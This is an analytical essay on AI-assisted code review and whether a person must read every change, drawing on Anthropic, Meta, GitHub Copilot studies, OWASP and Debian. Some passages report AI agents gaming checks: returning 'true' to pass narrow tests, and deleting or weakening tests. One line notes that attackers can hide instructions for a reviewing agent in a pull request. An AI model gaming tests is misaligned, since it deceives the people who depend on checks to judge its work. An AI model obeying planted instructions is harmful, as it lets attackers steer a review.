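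A classifier then estimates the risk of the change, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the process, lists billing, CI files and the auto-updater, which installs new versions on users' computers. A fault in the updater could prevent the team from delivering the fix. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), who directs the team's engineering, also wants human experts for legal risk, security-sensitive code and product taste.

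Approved changes go into a merge queue, which applies each one to the latest main branch and runs the checks again. This should catch cases like Fowler's, where two changes worked separately but failed together. New features start behind a flag, and Anthropic's employees use them first. The features then go to users who have chosen the latest version, and later to those on the stable version. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems, and can turn off the flag or revert the change.

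The team introduced this gradually, as Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. At first people reviewed everything. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring human review of files where it judged that the machine reviewer caught every problem. Core parts of the product still have owners who read every change.

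When a code change causes an incident, the team adds it to the reviewer's test cases. According to paddo, the team keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on past incidents. This should stop the reviewer from missing the same fault twice, but the test cases can include only faults that somebody noticed.

Coding agents and automated reviewers can also create more work for each other. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Findings about older code can turn a one-line fix into a repair of the surrounding code, but they can also be valuable. Anthropic advertises its product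 with an old bug that the product found in code a pull request happened to touch.

### Fewer reverts per merge

From June to September 2026, the number of merged requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 percent. Wang gives no absolute numbers, and the total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 requests in June and reverted 50, exactly doubling the merges and cutting the reverted share by exactly 40 percent would mean 2,000 merges and 60 reverts in September.

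This is good evidence that the process didn't lead to a wave of visible failures. It doesn't show that machine review made the changes safer, because there was no comparison group and other things changed too. The models improved. Wu told Willison in July that the newest one, Fable, was a "step change". The work may also have become easier. By July, 65 percent of the product engineers' requests came through Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the chat program Slack and can respond to bug reports without being asked. The team still preferred Claude Code for its most complex tasks. If small bug fixes made up more of the merges in September than in June, the share of reverts could have fallen with no change in review.

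Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody noticed or that the team fixed with another change, and some faults from September may not have surfaced by mid-October. To find out what the process misses, the team could have an engineer review a random tenth of the pull requests that need no human approval and count the serious defects she finds.

### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta, where engineers could not skip review in 2025, now merges some changes that no person has reviewed. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and merged over 331,000. It handles them differently depending on where they come from:

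- **Programs with fixed rules.** Engineers vet the program once, and RADAR then accepts its diffs without an AI review of each, much as Google does with large-scale changes.
- **Agents.** Meta's agent works from runbooks, stored prompts for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and engineers rarely reverted or rejected them. There is also a daily limit for each runbook.
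- **People.** The author needs enough experience and responsibility for the code, and the change must not touch certain sensitive areas.

A machine-learning model then scores the risk that the diff will cause an incident. Diffs from runbooks with a strong safety record can proceed if their scores are in the lowest 50 percent. The limit is the lowest 20 percent for other runbooks and normally the lowest 5 percent for people. It is strictest for people because they could be making any kind of change, while a runbook repeats one kind of edit.

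Finally, a language model reads the code. It accepts a diff only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part fits a category that Meta considers safe, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of dead code. The shipping fix is small, but it would probably not qualify because it changes what customers pay. The categories aren't foolproof, since a diff that removes code doesn't show that the code is dead.

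Diffs that RADAR reviewed are reverted at a third of the rate of other diffs and cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The comparison is skewed in RADAR's favor because it handles only changes that already looked safe. In the paper's example, the risk model flags 10 percent of diffs and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent cause only 40 percent of the incidents, so their incident rate is less than a thirteenth of the flagged diffs' rate before anyone has reviewed either group. The results show that Meta can pick out a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble, but not how much the language model's review adds or whether people would have caught the remaining incidents.

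Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduces the median time to close a diff by over 330 percent. A duration can't fall by more than 100 percent, so they presumably mean that diffs reviewed by people took several times as long to close. The median time spent in review fell by 35 percent.

Many open-source projects seem to apply a rule like this informally. Agarwal and colleagues found that these projects skip review far more often for agents' test changes than for agents' bug fixes. For pull requests written by people, the unreviewed share varied only from 8 percent for new features to 14 percent for CI changes.

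### Effects on people's workload

A machine reviewer could save maintainers time, but it could also attract more requests. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, examined both possibilities after GitHub released a preview of Copilot code review in February 2025. They followed 689 maintainers who began to use it and 1,902 who didn't, across 3,937 Python projects. They compared the change in each user's activity with that of maintainers who had not yet started using it.

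After adopting Copilot's reviews, maintainers handled about 10 percent more pull requests, with 14 percent more review comments on each. Requests from human accounts rose by 8 percent on average and those from bots by 5 percent. The bot increase lasted, but the human increase was mostly a spike in the first month. After that, human requests fell below the comparison group's level. Human requests also got smaller, with 14 percent fewer added lines and 34 percent fewer files.

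Xu and colleagues call this a natural experiment because GitHub chose the release date. But each maintainer chose when to start using Copilot, and someone who expects a busy month has a good reason to start then. That could explain some of the first month's spike.

The study also examined how quickly requests were merged. At any given moment, an open request that Copilot had reviewed was more likely to be merged than one it hadn't reviewed if it came from a human account (by 4.2 percent), but less likely if it came from a bot (by 21.5 percent). In a second model, which accounted for size but didn't separate people from bots, a reviewed request of average size was 15.7 percent more likely to be merged at any given moment. Each doubling of the added lines reduced that advantage by about 2 percent.

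These comparisons are weaker than those between maintainers, because somebody has to ask for Copilot's review. A maintainer might merge routine bot updates at once and ask Copilot to review the ones that look suspicious. The reviewed requests would then be slower even if the reviews helped.

The result for bots is also weak evidence about coding agents. Most of the bots, such as Dependabot, follow fixed rules. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to agents, and they opened 1.7 percent of all requests. Codex and Claude Code normally use the developer's account, so the study counts their requests as human.

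The survey by Newman and colleagues also found no sign that machine review helps developers keep up with the volume of requests. None of its four measures, which covered using AI for review and often seeing its comments, was associated with less difficulty. Developers who had used AI to review were slightly more likely to struggle. The interviews suggest that this is because people turn to AI when they have too much to review, so the survey can't show what would have happened without it.

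Of the same developers, 78 percent said that AI had made their reviews better, and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Even when reviews get faster, people can fall behind if the number of pull requests grows faster still.

### Accuracy and cost

Most published accuracy figures concern false alarms. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites two from industry. A system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a precision of 75 percent, meaning a quarter of its comments were wrong. At Ericsson, developers rated 96 percent of 206 findings as correct but considered only 69 percent of those important enough to fix, so they judged about a third of all the findings either wrong or not worth fixing.

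Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This isn't comparable with the Ericsson figure, which comes from developers rating a set of findings. An engineer who thinks a comment from Anthropic's reviewer is wrong can ignore it instead of marking it, and the comment then isn't counted as incorrect.

There is much less evidence on missed defects, which matter most for approval. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54 percent of respondents said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time. This was the most common complaint, just ahead of wordy or complicated comments. Human reviewers also miss a lot, as the jEdit experiment showed. In the same survey, 46 percent of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. If people read less closely because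 a machine has already commented, the two reviews together catch fewer defects than separate tests of each would suggest.

Comments also help only if somebody acts on them. Forty-five percent of respondents said that authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. One interviewee blamed the first version of the company's review bot, which was so noisy that people learned to ignore it.

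Reviews by Anthropic's product cost $15 to $25 on average, and more for large or complex requests (Anthropic). At $20 each, reviewing the shop's 12 requests a week costs about $240. If a machine review saves half an hour of a developer's time, and her time costs $80 an hour, the shop saves $20 per request after paying for the review. If she still reads everything, the review is an extra expense that only the bugs it finds can justify.

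The cost also depends on code that the request doesn't change. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran four review agents and one fixing agent on 465 agent requests, using three different language models. They compared the number of tokens used, the units of text by which AI companies bill, with CodeHealth, which scores a file's maintainability from 1 to 10. Among requests with the same number of changed lines, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens. Going from the study's typical unhealthy code (2.8) to its typical healthy code (9.7) would reduce the cost by roughly 22 to 35 percent.

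The agents took more steps on unhealthy code but didn't write more comments. The association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the files, so much of the extra work may come from reading long files. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, the company that sells the score.

### When the same model writes and reviews

In the Claude Code team's process, Claude writes the code, looks for bugs in it and votes on the findings. paddo objects that the votes are not independent, because copies of one model can share a blind spot.

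If three reviewers each miss 30 percent of bugs and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7 percent of bugs get past all three. If they all miss the same bugs, 30 percent still get through, however many reviewers the team adds. Copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between, so the benefit of adding more copies depends heavily on how often they miss the same bugs.

paddo's evidence comes from personal projects, where a model from another company often reviews changes that Claude has already reviewed. In 51 such reviews between 20 September and 27 October 2026, the second model found at least one real bug 45 times and a serious one 29 times. One was a refund that the program counted twice after a payment service failed to respond in time. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

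These numbers are rough, as paddo says. Claude reviewed at a medium effort setting, some of the code changed between the two reviews, and a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases. Claude also decided which findings were real. The bigger problem is that paddo didn't have Claude review the same changes twice. A second review might have found many of the bugs, since a reviewer can miss something once and notice it later.

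A separate experiment by paddo suggests that running the same model again doesn't always help. Given the same coding task four times, Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests every time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. The experiment was about writing code, but a model that keeps making the same mistake may also miss it in review. On another task, models from every company failed, so adding a second company's model doesn't remove all shared blind spots.

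*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) offers larger but less direct evidence. Machine reviewers mostly review requests from their own product. In the study, 89 percent of the agent requests that Copilot reviewed were Copilot's. The reviewers don't seem more lenient with these requests. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own product's requests and 1.49 on others, and the reviewers from Devin and Amazon Q showed similar gaps. Codex's reviewer left about 0.9 on both. A minority of requests with many comments accounts for most of the differences. However, comment counts can't show whether the writer and reviewer miss the same bugs, because a bug that neither recognises gets no comment.

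One reply is that the reviewing agent starts in a fresh context. This should help if the first agent misread a file early on and based its later work on that mistake, but it doesn't fill gaps in what the model knows.

Another approach is to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends three kinds of tests. End-to-end tests run the whole program the way a customer would use it. Property tests check that a general rule holds for many generated inputs. Differential tests run two versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

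For the shipping fix, a differential test would show that only orders of exactly 50 euros now cost less to ship, which is more useful to a reviewer than the diff alone. A property test might check that shipping never gets more expensive as the basket total rises, but the old code passes this test despite the bug. Writing a test that the old code fails requires knowing that the shop promised free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more.

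A model from another company would also lack that information unless the promise is in the issue, the description or the code. Adding a second model is cheap, and paddo's results suggest it is worthwhile, but for bugs like this one the shop would gain more by writing down what it promised.

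## Whether a person must read every change

If the shop writes down its promise of free shipping from 50 euros, a machine reviewer can check the fix against it. Does a person still have to read the diff? Newman and colleagues describe two camps, one that sees human review as the obstacle to faster development and one that wants people involved and accountable at every step. They disagree partly because they use the word "review" for several different things.

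### Reading, understanding, approving and answering

Reading a change means going through its diff. Understanding it means knowing what the program will now do and why somebody wanted that. Approving it means recording a decision to let it merge, often with just a click. Answering for it means explaining that decision later, taking the blame if it was wrong, and making sure somebody repairs the damage.

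A person can read, understand or approve a change without doing the other two. A reviewer who has never heard of the promise can read every line of the shipping fix without understanding it. The developer who reported the bug may understand the fix without having read it. A colleague can approve it without doing either. One developer in Newman's interviews said of authors in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

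### What each side requires

In August 2026 the volunteers who develop Debian, a free operating system, voted on eight proposals about language models. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) beat every rival in head-to-head counts, including a complete ban, which it beat by 287 votes to 115. It allows contributors to use AI, but they should understand, review and test the output before submitting it, and they remain accountable for it. The resolution doesn't require a second person to read the work, although Newman and colleagues list Debian among the projects that require human review of all pull requests.

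The stricter *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, tells developers to give every AI-generated change a human owner, read the full diff instead of trusting the summary, and never accept an AI's approval in place of a person's. A developer who approves a change is supposed to have reviewed and understood it. The approver could still be the person who started the agent.

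OWASP requires human review, but StrongDM, a security software company, doesn't let people on its AI team write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). According to StrongDM, they instead specify what they want and correct the system as a whole. The team first relied on tests, but its agents passed narrow ones with code that just returned "true". It now writes scenarios that describe what users do, and often keeps them outside the codebase so that agents can't rewrite them to match their code. A language model judges what share of scenario runs would satisfy a user. The team also built imitations of six outside services, such as Slack and Jira, so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy reports no figures on faults or outages.

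One team at OpenAI made it optional for people to read changes. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's internal product, which has about a million lines, all written by Codex within five months. Agents review each other's work and often merge their own pull requests, while engineers set priorities and check the results. Few checks block a merge, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes more slowly.

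*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the general case against mandatory human review. Monperrus, one of the researchers behind Repairnator, argues that agents can now serve every goal of review more cheaply than people, and that requiring people to review agents' code creates a queue and a false sense of security.

| | Must a person read it? | Must a person approve it? | Who answers for it? |
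|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Yes, the full diff | Yes | The developer who accepted it |
| Debian | Yes, the contributor | No second person | The contributor |
| Monperrus | Only some changes | For high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code | A named person, for regulated code |
| OpenAI's team | No | No | Not stated |
| StrongDM's team | Forbidden | No | Not stated |

### The argument for reading everything

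The case for universal human reading has four premises:

1. Reading catches faults that other checks miss.
2. People can read changes as fast as they arrive.
3. Only someone who has read a change can answer for it.
4. A team must understand its own code.

The first, third and fourth points are each a reason for a person to read every change, and the second is that doing so is possible. A critic who refutes only the first would still need to answer the third and fourth.

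### Premise 1: faults that other checks miss

Agents sometimes delete or weaken tests so that the test run passes, and OWASP warns that tests written by the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance. A person who reads the diff can see such edits to the tests and may also know things that the repository doesn't contain, such as what the shop promised.

Monperrus objects that people are poor at finding deep faults and mostly comment on style, while an agent can consider the whole file, the tests and the history of every function together. Anthropic reports that 16 percent of its pull requests got substantive review comments before it introduced its machine reviewer, and 54 percent afterwards, so people had evidently left a lot without comment. But a comment doesn't always identify a defect, and a machine that finds more faults overall may still miss some that a person would catch.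 Much of Monperrus's evidence comes from SWE-bench, which measures how well agents fix problems, not how well they notice faults in others' fixes. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a pull request, and that no complete defence exists.

A person's knowledge helps only if she applies it to the right change. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view mail nearly all the time. The team noticed this after the merge.

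The premise is true of some changes, but a person must read *every* change only if nobody can tell in advance which ones need a person. *Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo on Martin Fowler's website, recommends directing human input to where it matters most, which assumes that somebody can tell. Monperrus would keep people for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, but also counts bug fixes among the changes an agent can approve alone. The shipping fix belongs in both groups. An agent that has never seen the promise probably won't ask for help, because it has no reason to suspect that one exists. This is a good reason to have people read at least some changes that look routine.

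### Premise 2: keeping up

Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Many teams can still keep up. The shop's reviewer, for example, manages 12 pull requests a week.

OpenAI's team could not have read every line. At 200 lines an hour, a million lines take 5,000 hours, and three engineers have only about 2,600 working hours in five months. People who still read changes can struggle to keep up. In Newman's survey, 62 percent of developers said they had found it difficult over the previous six weeks, and 18 percent disagreed. Osmani also cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. In that data, merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent as teams went from low to high AI use, and disciplined teams fared no better than others.

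Someone who thinks a person should read every change can answer that teams choose how many changes to produce. The shop could stop its agent at 16 requests a week, much as Lamb's project caps open requests. Monperrus replies that this throws away the benefit of using agents. The size of that loss depends on what the extra code is worth. Osmani cites GitClear's estimates that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12 percent more than they did a year earlier. Osmani concludes that four times the code brings a tenth more value. This conclusion combines two different comparisons, so it doesn't show that most of the extra code is worthless.

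Even a reviewer with enough hours may not review well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who approve one thing after another stop paying attention, and people who no longer do the work lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person accepts. The paper concerns AI agents in general, and much of its evidence comes from other fields and from self-reports. But its argument is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that, over time, reviewers approved more of the agents' requests and commented less.

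One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while it runs. Their reply is weaker for pull requests, because the reviewer gets a finished diff and can take her time if nobody is rushing her.

Monperrus and Mitchell's group agree that tired people approve changes they haven't examined. Monperrus would remove human review, while Mitchell and colleagues would fix it by planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and dropping targets that reward fast approval. Mitchell and colleagues don't test these measures on code review, so it remains unclear whether they would work there or what resources they would require.

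### Premise 3: answering for a change

OWASP reasons that an AI tool can't take responsibility for its code, so the developer who accepts the code must take it, even if she says "the AI wrote it". If she has to defend her decision to accept the code, she ought to know what is in it.

But people are routinely responsible for code they haven't read. The shop is responsible to its customers for the PDF library in its invoicing system. Google's global approvers are responsible for thousands of edits and read only the exceptions. Both can still give a reason for relying on the unread code. The shop can point to the library's track record, and the approvers can point to a check against a known pattern. Monperrus would govern agents' reviews like other automatic checks.

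The defender replies that a reason for trusting a process doesn't explain what went wrong in a particular case. If the shop overcharges a customer, telling them that its machine reviewer is usually right doesn't explain the error. The law may be a problem too. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that rules like StrongDM's reverse how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not prepared for this.

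Whether a person must read a change to answer for it depends on what "answer for" means. If it means taking the blame, they don't have to, because a company can blame someone who has read nothing. The requirement is more plausible if answering for a change means explaining it and fixing any problems with it, but that takes an understanding of the change, and reading the diff is only one way to get it.

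### Premise 4: understanding the code

Teams used to learn how their systems fitted together by reading each other's diffs. One of Newman's interviewees called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and so was reluctant to automate it. According to the proposal to ban AI from Debian, newcomers who depend on language models don't learn how the project's packages work, so they can't replace the developers who burn out.

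Critics can point out that people rarely understand all of their code anyway. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. Monperrus expects agents to explain code on request, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that review used to start. OpenAI's team keeps its plans and design decisions in the repository and uses programs to enforce rules about which parts of the code may depend on which others.

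That team's experience also shows why somebody has to watch the codebase as a whole. Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until the work became too much. Agents now look for such patterns regularly and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo admits that nobody knows how well the design of such a codebase will stay coherent over years.

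How much understanding a team needs depends on the software. Osmani asks what happens when it breaks, how long the code will be in use and how many people have to understand it. A developer working alone on a prototype has no team to keep informed. If the software runs a shop that takes payments, someone should understand each important part, but that doesn't require a person to read every change.

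### What a defect count can settle

The first two premises are empirical. The shop could test both by having someone read a random sample of machine-approved changes and record the hours it takes. The fourth is only partly empirical. A company could compare how long repairs take in code that people have read and in code that nobody has, but it would still have to decide how long an outage to accept.

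The third premise is mostly about responsibility. If machine review missed half as many faults as people did in every kind of change, the shop would have a good reason to rely on it. But the shop would still have to decide who can stop a release, who compensates an overcharged customer, and whether that customer deserves an explanation from a person who understands what happened. Perfect human review wouldn't settle these questions either, because the person who asked for a change might deserve more of the blame than the person who read it.

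### Three cases

A colleague sees that the tests on the shipping fix have passed and clicks "approve" without opening the diff. This satisfies GitHub's rule but not OWASP's. It could satisfy Debian's if the developer who submitted the fix had read it herself. The shop has waited for a check that didn't happen, and its records now make it look as if two people examined the change. It would be more honest to drop the approval requirement for such changes, and better still to give the colleague time to read them.

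The developer reads the agent's summary instead of the diff and runs a differential test, which confirms that the fix affects only orders of exactly 50 euros. She knows more about the effect on customers than somebody who only read the code. But if the agent also changed a CI file, the test won't reveal it, and the summary may not mention it. According to OWASP, the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is that people concentrate on the change they asked for and miss edits elsewhere. A program that flags unexpected files would catch many of these edits. She can then answer for the shipping price, though not for anything she didn't check.

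Suppose an online shop's checkout fails at three in the morning. The developer on call is responsible for the code, but an agent wrote it, machines approved it and nobody has ever read it. She can turn off the feature or revert the change without understanding the code. Neither will correct the 400 orders that already have wrong prices, and reverting the change may break later ones that depend on it. An agent offers an explanation and a fix, and she has to decide whether to trust a second change that nobody has read.

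A colleague who had read the code in the spring might not have helped, since he may have forgotten it or left. But a reviewer who couldn't follow the code could have insisted on a simpler version, as Lamb does. That night she needs code she can understand quickly, and reading changes before they merge is one way to get it.

If an engineer's managers decided that nobody had to read the code, they, not she, should be held responsible for a fault that reading would have caught. Their decision would be easier to defend if it led to fewer outages overall, but blaming her would still be unfair.
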